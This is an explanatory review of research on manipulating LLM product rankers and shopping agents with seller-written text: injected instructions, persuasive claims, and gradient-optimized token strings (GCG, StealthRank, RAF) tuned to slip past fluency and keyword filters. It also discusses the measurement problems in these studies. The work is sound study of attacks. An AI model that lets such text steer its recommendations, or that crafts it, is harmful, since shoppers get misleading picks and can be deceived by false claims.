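# Experiments on how product text sways language-model recommendations

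## How a language model chooses a product and what a seller can change

Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage, now recommend products in online shops, search engines and chatbots. When a shopper types a request, software gathers candidate products, and the model reads about them and returns a ranked list or a single pick. Some systems also place the order. Much of what the model reads comes from sellers, who gain from a high rank. Since at least 2024, researchers have therefore run experiments in which they change the text about one product, called the target product, leave the rest alone, and measure how far the target moves in the ranking.

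A product's listing is the text about it that the seller controls (title, description, specifications, claims). An LLM ranker is a model that reads a query and several listings and returns the listings in order of preference. A shopping agent is a model that chooses or buys on the user's behalf. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for editing one's own content so that an LLM-powered engine shows it more prominently. GEO is the successor to search engine optimization, which means shaping web pages to rank well in a search engine. The term covers both adding a missing specification and inserting a command to the AI into the description.

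### How much people shop this way

On Cyber Monday 2026, visits to US retail sites from AI services were up 91% on the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Those visits led to a purchase 72% more often than other visits, compared with 17% more often a year earlier. Adobe counts clicks on links, so it misses anyone who took a chatbot's advice and then went to the shop on their own. Amazon says more than 400 million customers used its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in twelve months, as Constantin reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (2026). *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use from 2025, in which requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of conversations.

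Shopping through an outside agent seems to be less common. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October 2026 that few customers do much of it yet because the experience is still poor. Jassy is not a neutral source, since Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's general-purpose assistant, from its store in September, as Herrera reported in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (2026). Meta, however, says shopping is already the top use of Muse.

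### From the request to the answer

Suppose a shop sells five coffee machines, all of them invented:

| Machine | Price | Rating (out of 5) | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $35 | 4.0 | One-cup drip machine with a reusable filter |
| Birch | $59 | 4.2 | Four-cup drip machine with a glass jug |
| Cedar | $89 | 4.1 | Ten-cup drip machine with a timer |
| Dogwood | $139 | 4.4 | Drip machine with a built-in grinder |
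| Elm | $199 | 4.3 | Espresso machine with a milk frother |

A buyer asks for a cheap coffee machine. The ratings are close, so a sensible ranking goes from the lowest price to the highest, with the Alder first and the Elm last. The seller of the Elm wants it ranked first.

The process starts with the user's query, which the system may add to. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT selects products using the user's saved preferences as well as the question, and gives more weight to price when the user names a budget.

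In the next step, retrieval, software searches a catalogue or the web and picks out some candidates. Sellers can give ChatGPT their data by uploading a product feed. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* requires nine fields, including title, description, price and availability, and suggests a maximum of 5,000 characters, or several hundred words, for the description. The seller can also fill in optional fields for the star rating and review count. A product that is eligible for search may still not appear. ChatGPT also draws on other retail sites and the public web, according to OpenAI's *Submit product feeds*. Its shopping research feature reads product pages directly, according to OpenAI's description of the feature.

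Outsiders know much less about how the search narrows all this down. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the companies publish only part of how their search picks sources and what each source adds to the answer. Laboratory experiments often skip this step. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, an early experiment with ten fictitious coffee machines, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) assume that the system has retrieved the target product, because otherwise the seller has no influence. Their results, and others built on the same assumption, therefore apply to a product that the search has already retrieved, and in a store with thousands of coffee machines it might never retrieve the Elm.

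The system then assembles a prompt, the full text that the model receives. Kumar and Lakkaraju's prompt has three parts. The first is the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, in this case to give a numbered list of recommendations. The second is the list of products, one per line, with labelled fields such as name, description and price. The third is the buyer's request.

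In the final step, the model ranks the candidate products. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, write this step as π = R(q, D), where q is the query, D is the set of candidate texts (ten in almost all their tests), R is the ranker and π is the order it returns. The ranker receives all the texts together and can compare them, so a sentence in one product's description can lower another product's rank. Some older ranking models, called cross-encoders, score each pair of query and product separately, so one product's description can't affect another's score.

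A shopping agent acts on its choice instead of returning a list. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock store that shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to find something good for a typical person, explains its reasoning, and calls a function that puts one product in the cart. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, simplified the choice to two product cards and a one-word reply, "left" or "right".

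A language model can give different answers to the same request. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews each of 117 real shopping questions three times, and the recommended products often changed between repetitions.

Models also tend to favor products because of their place in the list, which is called position bias. Allouah and colleagues shuffled their eight products at random 500 times per product category, also varying prices, ratings and promotional tags, and estimated how much each factor affected the choice. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to pick a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and about 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the leftmost column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the middle two. Telling the models to ignore position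 made no significant difference, and strong position effects remained when the agent received a plain data list instead of the screenshot.

The exact ratios come from 2025 models and may not hold for their successors. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash was enough to switch its preference from the bottom row to the top. In an experiment on seller text, the Elm could therefore climb with an unchanged listing, just because it came first in the prompt. Nimase and colleagues guard against this by running every comparison over the same ten random orders.

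### Why a seller's words affect the choice

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. In Kumar and Lakkaraju's description of LLM search, the system joins the product information and the query into a single sequence of text. So when the model begins its answer, the text before it includes the shop's instructions, the buyer's request, and the Elm's price and sales copy. Chat formats use markers to show where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins, and developers train models to treat the parts differently. But the markers are tokens too, and in Kumar and Lakkaraju's layout the listings and the buyer's request are in the same turn.

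When a language model writes a ranked list, it starts with the number one and a product name. Anything in the prompt that makes "Elm" a more probable name at that point moves the Elm coffee maker toward the top. Suppose the seller adds three sentences to the product's description. The first gives the brewing time, the second calls the Elm a favorite of coffee lovers everywhere, and the third is a request for the AI to put it first. A human shopper would use the brewing time, discount the boast and be puzzled by the request. The model has to draw the same distinctions from the wording alone, because all three sentences appear in the same field of the listing.

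The request to the AI is a case of prompt injection, in which text that a model reads acts as an instruction. It is the easiest of the three to condemn, because a product description should not contain instructions for the shop's software. The boast is harder to judge. As Yu and colleagues point out, manipulative text need not contain any instruction, and it targets the choice of the best item, which honest text is also supposed to inform. A model that ignored all descriptions would avoid this manipulation, but it would also lose information it needs to choose well for buyers.

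Buecheler and colleagues caution that a model is not necessarily making a mistake when it responds to a claim that 10,000 customers chose a product, because the claim, if true, is informative. A shift in choice isolates the effect of presentation only when the wording changes and the facts stay the same, as when "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" replaces "1 out of 10 buyers returns it".

### What the seller controls and what it can see

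Most experiments give the seller the same narrow powers. In Yu and colleagues' setup, the seller can rewrite or append to its own listing but cannot change the query, the ranker or other listings. The seller also cannot control whether its listing is retrieved, what the system prompt contains, or where in the prompt the listing appears. Buecheler and colleagues treat the order of options as something the platform controls. The seller can still disparage rivals by name in its own listing, as some of the texts tested by Yu and colleagues do.

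Sellers also set prices, and for a buyer who wants a cheap machine, a price cut would be the honest way to make a product more likely to be recommended. Experiments on text usually hold the price fixed so that only the words can account for a change in the recommendation. Buecheler and colleagues instead raise the price to find out how large a premium a persuasive sentence can offset.

On a live service, the line between what a seller can and cannot change is less clear. OpenAI lists third-party content among the things ChatGPT considers, and its review summaries draw on public websites whose reviews OpenAI does not verify, so a determined seller can add text in places other than its own page. OpenAI also lists the model's answer before it looks at any new search results. For a famous brand, that answer presumably reflects years of articles and reviews in the training data, which a seller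 cannot change by editing a listing. Fictitious coffee machines have no such history, so product text may affect their recommendations more than those of products the model already knows. Very large effects found with invented catalogues may therefore be smaller for real products.

Sellers also differ in how much of the ranker they can see. A seller with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and can compute how a small change to the listing would alter the probability of each answer. This requires the model's developer to have published the weights. A seller with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, so it tries a description, sees where the Elm ranks, and tries another. A seller with no access writes the text once and never tests it against the ranker.

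Nimase and colleagues observe that an attacker who has a model's weights would still not know the prompt that the platform wraps around the listings. Much therefore depends on transfer, meaning whether text made for one model, prompt or catalogue still works on another. Black-box access is also much weaker in a live shop than in the laboratory. An experimenter can swap in a new description and query the ranker again at once. Anyone can ask ChatGPT for a coffee machine, but the answers vary from one request to the next, and OpenAI warns that changes to prices and shipping terms can take a while to show up.

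### Five ways to change a listing

The changes that researchers have tried fall roughly into five kinds, here applied to the Elm:

1. Optimized strings: a program uses the model's weights to swap tokens in a short passage, over and over, until the model is likely to name the Elm first, and the passage often ends up as gibberish.
2. Instructions: the seller adds text that addresses the AI and tells it to prefer the Elm.
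3. Arguments refined by querying: a second language model drafts a case for the Elm, such as a mock analysis or a first-person review, and revises it according to where the ranker places the machine.
4. Plain rewrites: a language model redoes the description in a set style, for instance with more statistics or a more authoritative tone, without ever consulting the ranker.
5. Single persuasive sentences: the seller appends one short claim about popularity, expert approval or low stock, and leaves the price, rating and specifications as they were.

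Optimized strings require the model's weights and refined arguments require queries, while the other three methods can work without either. The boundaries between these methods aren't strict. Nimase and colleagues, for example, class as black-box a method that asks a language model once for a persuasive passage and never queries the ranker, so it needs no more access than a plain rewrite. Shoppers read the listing too, so sellers have a reason to prefer fluent text. A line of gibberish in the Elm's description might lead the model to recommend it but still put off the customer.

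## How the experiments measure a change in ranking or purchase

Researchers use several measures of how changing a listing's text affects a product's ranking or purchases, and the same text can appear very effective by one measure and nearly useless by another.

### Rank gain, success rate and purchase share

Nimase and colleagues use the normalized rank gain, which is the number of places gained divided by the most places a product could gain:

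gain = (rank before − rank after) / (L − 1)

Here L is the number of products in the list, and rank 1 is the best. Suppose the shop now lists ten coffee machines, and a new description moves the Elm from eighth place to second. It has risen six places out of a possible nine, so its gain is 6/9 ≈ 0.67. A move from last to first gives a gain of 1, no movement gives 0, and a drop in rank gives a negative gain.

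This formula gives a rise from tenth to ninth the same score, 0.11, as a rise from second to first, which probably increases coffee machine sales far more. Averages are even harder to interpret, because a mean gain of 0.11 could come from every product rising one place, or from one product in nine rising from last to first while the others don't move.

The starting rank also limits the gain. If each of the ten machines is the target once and every one reaches first place, the average gain is 0.5, because the average machine started halfway up the list. A gain of 0.4 would therefore be very strong in an experiment that targets every product, but middling in one that promotes only last-placed products.

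The earlier *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a different scale. In its lists of eight, it gives 8 points to the first product the model mentions, 7 to the next, and 0 to any product the model leaves out. It also divides a product's gain in points by the gap between its starting score and 8. A product that moves from second to first has therefore closed 100% of the gap, whereas its normalized rank gain is 1/7, or 0.14. With GPT-4 Turbo as the ranker, the target products gained 5 points on average, which is 83% of the gap but a normalized rank gain of only about 0.71.

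The promotion success rate is simpler. It is the share of trials in which the target product ends in the top k places:

success rate at top k = (trials in which the target's final rank is k or better) / (all trials)

If the Elm ranks 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 10 in ten trials, its success rate is 30% at top 1, 60% at top 3 and 70% at top 5. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 80.3%, 86.6% and 91.4% at the same cut-offs for its best strategy, tested on products from 15 Amazon categories.

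The success rate includes products that already ranked high before the edit. A ranker that shuffled ten products at random would put the target in the top five half the time, so a 50% success rate at top 5 can mean that the text had no effect. Nimase and colleagues therefore also report separately the targets that moved into first place after the edit. In their data, 9% of targets ranked first without an edit.

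Experiments on agents that buy usually measure purchase share, the fraction of trials in which the agent picks the target product. If an agent buys the Elm in 30 of 200 trials with the old description and in 52 of 200 with the new one, the Elm's share rises from 15% to 26%. A report could describe this as an increase of 11 percentage points or a relative increase of 73%. Purchase share doesn't capture improvements in ranking that fall short of a purchase, such as when a new description moves the Elm from last choice to a close second.

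Allouah and colleagues measured purchase shares in this way, running 200 trials before and 200 after a model rewrote one product's description. The average gain ranged from 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Hardly any seller would have seen a gain near the average, because three-quarters of the combinations of product category and model showed no statistically significant change, while mousepads gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. Some of the nonsignificant results may be small real effects, since a share of 25% estimated from 200 trials has a standard error of about 3 points.

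### Design choices that change the score

The choice of target product matters a great deal. Kumar and Lakkaraju picked two coffee machines by hand, one that the model almost never recommended and one that usually came second. Pfrommer and colleagues promoted the lowest-ranked product in each category. Allouah and colleagues drew a product at random from those that had made at least one sale, so their result doesn't apply to products that the agent never buys. Nimase and colleagues targeted every product in every list, so they didn't have to choose.

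A product can start last in the prompt or last in the model's ranking. For Jin and colleagues, these were nearly the same, because they always promoted the last item the search returned and the models mostly kept the search engine's order. Without the added text, that item never reached the top five. Their design measures how well a text overcomes a bad place in the prompt. It is less informative about a product that ranks low because it's a poor match, like the $199 Elm for a buyer who wants something cheap.

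The measured effect also depends on the competing products. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which reports choice experiments on 17 models, found that every promotional phrase it tested shifted the average choice significantly once the competing products had the same price and rating, which is rare in real markets.

The order of the product list also affects the result. Kumar and Lakkaraju optimized their text with the products in a fixed order, and with that order the text moved both machines to the top most of the time. When they shuffled the products, the text improved the first machine's rank in only about 40% of trials, and it lowered the second machine's rank about as often as it raised it. They largely fixed this by also shuffling the list during optimization.

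Experiments that shuffle the order must also choose how to combine the results. Nimase and colleagues take the median rank over their ten random orders. Suppose the Elm ranks eighth in every order, and a new text moves it to first in four of the ten but leaves it eighth in the rest. Its median rank is still eighth, so its gain is 0. Its mean rank improves to 5.2, which would be a gain of 0.31. The median is stricter because a text that works in only a minority of orders gets no gain.

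Balancing the order of the products doesn't remove position bias. In the two-product trials run by Buecheler and colleagues, each product came first half the time, so a model that always picked the first product would choose the target in exactly 50% of trials, just as a model with no preference would be expected to. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first product about 97% of the time, so they left it out of their comparisons between models.

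Experimenters also need a rule for ranking products that the model leaves out. Kumar and Lakkaraju print an answer that names only three of the ten machines, so a model can leave out most products. They rank a missing product below the whole list, and Nimase and colleagues likewise give it rank L + 1, or 11 in a list of ten. Under that rule, if the Elm goes from unlisted to third, it gains (11 − 3)/9, or 0.89. If a missing machine instead received the average of the seven remaining places, which is seventh, the gain would be (7 − 3)/9, or 0.44.

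The rule matters less when the prompt requires a complete ranking, as in the experiment by Nimase and colleagues, but their main ranker still left out the target product in 3.6% of its rankings of unaltered lists. When a summary was added to the start of the product's description, it left out the target in 6.3% of rankings, possibly because the text was longer. Some of the drop in rank with that method may therefore come from incomplete rankings.

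### Why a thousand trials may be only six

Large trial counts can give a false sense of precision. Nimase and colleagues use 729 targets from only 83 lists. Products in the same list share a query, a set of rivals and an original ranking, so if one list is easy to manipulate, up to ten results rise together.

The standard correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per list and ρ is the correlation between them. With about 8.8 targets per list and a correlation of, say, 0.5, the 729 targets would give about as much information as 149 independent ones.

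Nimase and colleagues use a cluster bootstrap. They draw whole lists at random, with replacement, recompute the average, and repeat this 5,000 times to see how much the average varies. Yu and colleagues do the same with whole queries. Resampling can't add variety that the data lack, and one of Nimase and colleagues' five datasets, STSData, has only three lists.

Buecheler and colleagues ran 1,152 trials for each persuasive sentence, but on only six pairs of products. One popularity claim offset a price premium of 10% on one pair of headphones and more than 26% on another. More trials on the same six pairs would make the estimates for those pairs more precise, but wouldn't show how much the effect varies across other products. The researchers warn that their confidence intervals may be too narrow for this reason.

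The average gain depends on how the datasets are weighted. Nimase and colleagues weight their five datasets equally, which gives RAF, a method that optimizes strings, a mean gain of 0.026. Weighting every target equally raises the mean to 0.097, because RAF does well on the dataset that supplies 399 of the 729 targets.

### The same texts under two scripts

A re-scoring by Nimase and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that the result can depend on how it is measured. They took texts made by StealthRank, a method that uses a model's weights to write short promotional passages, and scored them unchanged with both StealthRank's own evaluation script and their shared protocol. The ranker was Llama-3.1-8B both times.

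| Dataset | Gain under StealthRank's script | Gain under the shared protocol | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| STSData | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Ragroll | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| LLM Rank Optimizer | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| C-SEO Bench | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| RewriteToRank | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mean of the five | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first column fits the published result. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average final rank of 1.46 out of 10 on STSData with this ranker, but gives no starting rank. If the targets started evenly spread over the list, at 5.5 on average, that is a gain of about 0.45, so the original result seems to hold up under the original script. Rivalry probably doesn't explain the second column, because Yue Zhao and Xiyang Hu worked on both papers.

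The scripts differed in at least four ways:

1. StealthRank's script wraps the prompt in the chat markers of Llama 2, an older model, although the ranker is Llama 3.1.
2. It lists the products in a different format.
3. It words the buyer's request differently.
4. The shared protocol takes the median over ten product orders.

Nimase and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They did produce new StealthRank texts using the correct chat markers, but these gained only 0.03 under the shared protocol, so optimizing with the right markers was not enough to restore the effect.

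The drop was more than tenfold on STSData and almost nothing on RewriteToRank, so dividing published gains by five, or by any other fixed number, won't correct them. StealthRank's script tests the texts in the setting they were generated for, while the shared protocol tests them in an unfamiliar one. A seller who doesn't know a shop's prompt also faces an unfamiliar setting, so the lower figures are a better guide to what that seller can expect, though neither script comes from a real shop.

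### When the score can go no higher

Once a text is strong enough that the language model picks the target nearly every time, experimenters can't use the choice rate to tell a strong influence from a stronger one. In the standard model of a choice between two products, the probability of picking the target is 1/(1 + e^−u), where u is the target's advantage. An advantage of 5 gives 99.3% and an advantage of 10 gives 99.995%. In 144 trials, the language model would pick the other product about once in the first case and almost never in the second, so the results would look nearly the same.

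When Buecheler and colleagues tested GPT-4o with equally priced headphones, it chose the pair with a strong best-seller claim in all 144 trials, but it also chose the pair with a bland factual sentence nearly every time. Almost any difference can break the tie between otherwise equivalent products, so these choice rates hardly showed which sentences were more persuasive. To compare them, the researchers raised the price of the product with the added sentence until GPT-4o chose it only half the time. They call this premium the price-equivalent. For the six sentences that had won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, it ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

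Choice rates can rank two influences in the wrong order. At equal prices, a product said to be running low in stock was chosen in 95% of trials, and a product described by how many customers keep it, rather than how many return it, was chosen in 72%. But the stock claim offset a price premium of only 1.6%, while the other wording offset 22.3%. The two results aren't fully comparable, because in the second case the rival product's text stated the same fact negatively.

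Ranking scores have the same limit. If a text always gets its product ranked first, a more persuasive text can't score higher. Success rates for reaching the top 5 hit their maximum sooner than success rates for reaching first place, so they are worse at telling strong methods apart.

### Comparing two published effects

Two results look directly comparable. Jin and colleagues report that 86.6% of targets reached the top three. Yu and colleagues used the same published attack code and also promoted the last item in a list that almost always had ten, but found rates of 47.0% for texts written as reasoning and 66.7% for texts written as reviews.

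The targets in the first study never reached the top three unaided, whereas those in the second were already there for 16.5% of queries. Subtracting these baselines widens the gap between the studies, leaving increases of about 50 points in the first and 31 in the second. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the ranker, while Jin and colleagues used four larger models. A sixth of the queries in the second study concerned web pages instead of products, and its attacks had at most five rounds to improve. The 86.6% figure is an average for the best strategy, while the other two figures describe one strategy each. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, and the two papers don't show which.

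A reader comparing two such numbers should first look for the score without any added text and, if the papers give enough detail, convert both results to the same measure. The reader should then check whether both studies used the same ranker, prompt and chat format, and whether the attacker could tune the text to that prompt. It also helps to know how each study chose its targets, shuffled the list and scored missing products, and how many separate lists or product pairs the trials covered. If both results are close to 100%, they can't show which text is stronger, even when everything else matches.

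## Token strings optimized against the model's weights

Adding a string of word fragments, markup and punctuation to a product's listing can move the product from the bottom of a language model's list to the top. Kumar and Lakkaraju showed this in 2024 with a program that used the model's weights to edit the string one token at a time. Later methods are designed to produce the same effect with text that could pass as sales copy.

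### How the search finds a string

The program needs a number that falls as the target product becomes more likely to come first. Kumar and Lakkaraju use the cross-entropy loss of an answer that opens with the target's name. For the Elm coffee machine, the loss is

L(s) = −log p("1. Elm" | prompt with s in the Elm's listing)

where s is the string and p is the probability that the model begins its answer this way. Suppose that without the string the model begins with "1." half the time, and then continues with "Elm" once in 500 cases. The probability is 0.001, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 6.9. If a string raises the chance of "Elm" after "1." to 90%, the probability becomes 0.45 and the loss drops to 0.8. Nothing in the formula rewards a string for making sense, so the search usually ends in gibberish.

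The loss is only a proxy for rank. In the sample answer in Kumar and Lakkaraju's paper, the model opens with a pleasantry instead of "1." but still lists the target product first.

To find s, they use greedy coordinate gradient search, a method from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which used it to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a string of 20 tokens allows about 640,000 single-token swaps, and each exact test requires a run of the model. Access to the weights lets the program skip nearly all of them:

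1. The program starts from a row of filler tokens.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss at each position in the string, which gives an estimate of how much every possible replacement token would change the loss.
3. These estimates are rough, because a gradient describes tiny changes and a swap is a jump from one whole token to another. The program therefore shortlists the most promising swaps, draws a random batch from the shortlist, and runs the model to get the exact loss for each.
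4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and returns to step 2.

The 2023 experiments tested 512 swaps per step, less than 0.1% of the possible swaps, for 500 steps. The loss doesn't fall at every step, because even the best swap tested can be worse than no swap. An older method, AutoPrompt, computed the same kind of gradient but tried replacements at only one position per step. With the same number of tests, AutoPrompt got Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to output a chosen harmful sentence in 25% of cases, while the newer search succeeded in 88%.

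Gibberish can work because a language model assigns probabilities to the next token after any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used the search to look for 20-token strings that would make open chat models reproduce 800 chosen sentences. For sentences of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time with Vicuna and 71% with the 7B version of Llama 2. For sentences of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% for Vicuna and 10% for Llama 2. They suggest that the string mainly affects the first few tokens of the answer, after which the model continues from its own words. That helps a seller, who needs the string to produce only a number and a product name, such as "1. Elm", because the model will then go on to describe the Elm unaided.

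Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, deleted tokens from garbled prompts one at a time and found that a single token, often a punctuation mark, had an outsized effect. Natural prompts also depend heavily on a few nouns and punctuation marks. In the two models whose training text the researchers could inspect, the garbled prompts used rarer tokens than natural ones did. The researchers suggest that models are undertrained on rare tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal to follow.

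### Ten coffee machines and a shuffled list

Kumar and Lakkaraju used Llama 2, an open model from 2023, to recommend products to an imaginary shopper who wanted an affordable coffee machine. One target was a $199 cold-brew machine that the model almost never recommended, and the other was an $89 machine that was usually the runner-up. They ran the search for 2,000 iterations per machine and then collected 200 answers with the string and 200 without it.

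With the ten products in a fixed order, the $199 machine reached first place within 100 iterations. The $89 machine dropped in rank for a few iterations, then also rose to first place and stayed there. The resulting recommendations can serve shoppers badly. In the sample answer, the model recommends the $199 machine first and calls it relatively inexpensive, puts a $349 machine third, and leaves out a $29 French press.

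With shuffled lists, the string still helped the $199 machine in about 40% of trials and made no difference in nearly all the rest, while the $89 machine fell about as often as it rose. This is probably because the $199 machine was already missing from most answers and had little room to fall, whereas the $89 machine started in second place.

In the original search, the same products always came before and after the string. The effect of each token depends on the text around it, so the search could lower the loss with tokens that worked only in that arrangement. Kumar and Lakkaraju therefore shuffled the product list at every iteration, so that the search in effect minimized the average of L(s) over many orders. A token swap that helps in only one order is likely to be undone when the next order comes up, so the swaps that survive tend to be those that help in most orders.

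Ten products can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and 2,000 iterations cover less than 0.1% of them. The search therefore has to find a string that also works on orders it hasn't tried. It succeeded, and with the new strings both machines rose far more often and seldom fell. The 2023 paper had used the same principle with harmful requests. A string optimized on 25 of them at once also worked on 84% of 100 new ones with Llama 2.

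### Adding fluency and avoiding sales words

Gibberish in a listing would puzzle shoppers, and filters that measure perplexity can catch it easily. StealthRank, the method from Tang and colleagues, tries to avoid both problems by minimizing a weighted sum:

E = λ₁ × ranking loss + λ₂ × fluency loss + λ₃ × sales-word penalty

The ranking loss uses the same idea as before. The fluency loss is low when each token is a likely continuation of the tokens before it. The penalty applies to listed words and phrases such as "recommend" and "top choice". The weights λ₁ to λ₃ set how much each term counts.

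StealthRank also searches differently, keeping a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text and adjusting all the scores together in the direction that lowers E. It adds random noise, which shrinks over time, to help the search escape local minima. At the end, it takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

Tang and colleagues varied the weights, using Llama-3.1-8B to rank coffee machines. The last column covers only texts that came from the later part of the search and put the target first.

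| Setting | Average rank | Perplexity | Texts with a listed sales word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms, balanced | 1.2 | 72 | 6% |
| Ranking loss only | 1.6 | 60 | 62% |
| Heavy sales-word penalty | 1.8 | 115 | 15% |
| Heavy fluency weight, no penalty | 1.1 | 59 | 88% |

The differences in rank are too small, relative to the variation between trials, to show which setting promotes a product best. The settings differ much more in the wording they produce. Without the penalty, the search found fluent text that worked, but most of it contained words that a simple keyword filter would flag. With a heavy penalty, the text was less natural and still contained more of those words than the balanced version did.

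Rank Anything First (RAF), from Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, writes its text from left to right. At each position, it uses gradients to shortlist tokens that score well on ranking and readability together, then computes both losses exactly and draws the next token at random, favoring those with low combined loss. The weight on readability changes from word to word:

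w = β × (H_max − H) / H_max

Here H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. H_max is the highest possible entropy, and β is a constant. After "stainless", the model gives "steel" a probability close to 1, so H is low and readability gets a large weight. When many words would fit, H is high, and RAF can choose the one that most improves the product's rank.

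Xing and colleagues found that RAF promoted products more effectively when it optimized for readability as well as rank. With Llama-3.1-8B and lists of ten products, the full method gave an average rank of 3.69. Without the readability term, the average was 5.01 and the text was far less fluent. They think the unconstrained search kept jumping between very different candidates and had trouble converging. With readability alone, the average rank was 5.81, so adding fluent text didn't help unless the search also optimized for rank.

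RAF can fail when either readability or ranking dominates. If the model gives one next word a high probability at every step, readability dominates, and the text reads well but doesn't affect the ranking. If the ranking term dominates, RAF can repeat stock phrases across different coffee machines, which a shop could spot. Fluent text can also be false. One of the printed examples credits an invented novel with a Pulitzer Prize, and another says that many users praise an invented coffee machine. Shoppers might believe these claims, though they would probably ignore gibberish.

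### The reported results

Both papers used the same three invented catalogues (books, cameras and coffee machines) and the same four small open models, and both tested Kumar and Lakkaraju's plain gradient search. The table gives the target product's average rank out of ten, where 1 is best. The RAF paper's figures are averages over the three catalogues.

| Ranker | StealthRank paper: StealthRank | StealthRank paper: plain search | RAF paper: RAF | RAF paper: StealthRank | RAF paper: plain search |
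|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 3.50 | 3.69 | 6.41 | 6.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.46 | 5.40 | 3.18 | 5.60 | 5.68 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.10 | 4.50 | 3.84 | 5.96 | 6.38 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.50 | 5.80 | 3.91 | 4.67 | 6.42 |

Each new method easily beats its predecessor in the paper that introduces it. But StealthRank's average rank with Llama is 1.46 in one paper and 6.41 in another, even though Xiyang Hu worked on both. Xing and colleagues say the earlier evaluation always put the target last in the prompt, and that they shuffled the list to remove this bias. Tang and colleagues say they too put the target at a random position when testing. The disagreement is unresolved in the papers, and StealthRank's scores can depend heavily on the evaluation script.

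The baseline is also uncertain, because Xing and colleagues calculated its average rank of 5.5 instead of measuring it. Their examples include a rank of 11 in lists of ten, which suggests that they rank omitted products below the whole list. If so, the true average without any added text would be above 5.5 whenever the model leaves products out. The plain search's average of 6.4 may therefore mean that its strings had no effect, rather than that they worsened the products' ranks.

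In the StealthRank paper, Tang and colleagues let the plain search test only 20 candidate strings per step, compared with 512 in the 2023 work, so a fuller search might have done better. RAF's lead over both rivals is large and appears with all four rankers, but the rankers are small models, and the lists are short and invented.

### What a seller would need

If the shop uses a model whose weights aren't public, the seller has to optimize the string on an open model and hope it works on the shop's model too. This seemed plausible in 2024, when Kumar and Lakkaraju pointed to the earlier harmful-request strings, which had a reported success rate of 53.6% on GPT-4. Newer closed models seem much harder to influence this way. When Xing and colleagues took camera texts made on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on GPT-5.1, RAF's average rank worsened from 3.37 to 5.76, about what would be expected with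 no added text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested gradient-optimized strings as injections against AI agents, a different task from ranking. Strings made on Qwen3-4B worked 61% of the time on that model and 25% on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The shop's secret prompt is another obstacle, since Nimase and colleagues found that such strings barely moved products under a prompt that wasn't used in the search. They suggest that optimizing over many prompts might help, much as shuffling helped with product order, but they didn't test this.

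Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Nimase and colleagues used roughly 400 GPU hours to run each of RAF and StealthRank on 729 products, or about half an hour per product. Reliability was a bigger problem for the plain search, since Kumar and Lakkaraju's published code produced valid strings for only one of the five datasets when run on Llama-3.1-8B.

A string that works can be fragile. Tang and colleagues saw a product go from first place to not being mentioned after one token changed. In Cherepanova and Zou's experiments, removing a single token cut the success rate of gibberish prompts to below 20%. A shop that shortens or reformats its sellers' descriptions might therefore break a string without noticing.

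The text often still looks wrong to a person. Nimase and colleagues print two examples for the same blender. The StealthRank text is partly garbled and ends with an open request for promotion, and the RAF text has the name of a rival's product after a boast. In human evaluations, people found StealthRank's text more natural than the plain search's gibberish, and RAF's more natural than StealthRank's. Neither evaluation compared the optimized text with ordinary product descriptions, which is the comparison a shopper would make.

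## Instructions to the AI placed in product pages

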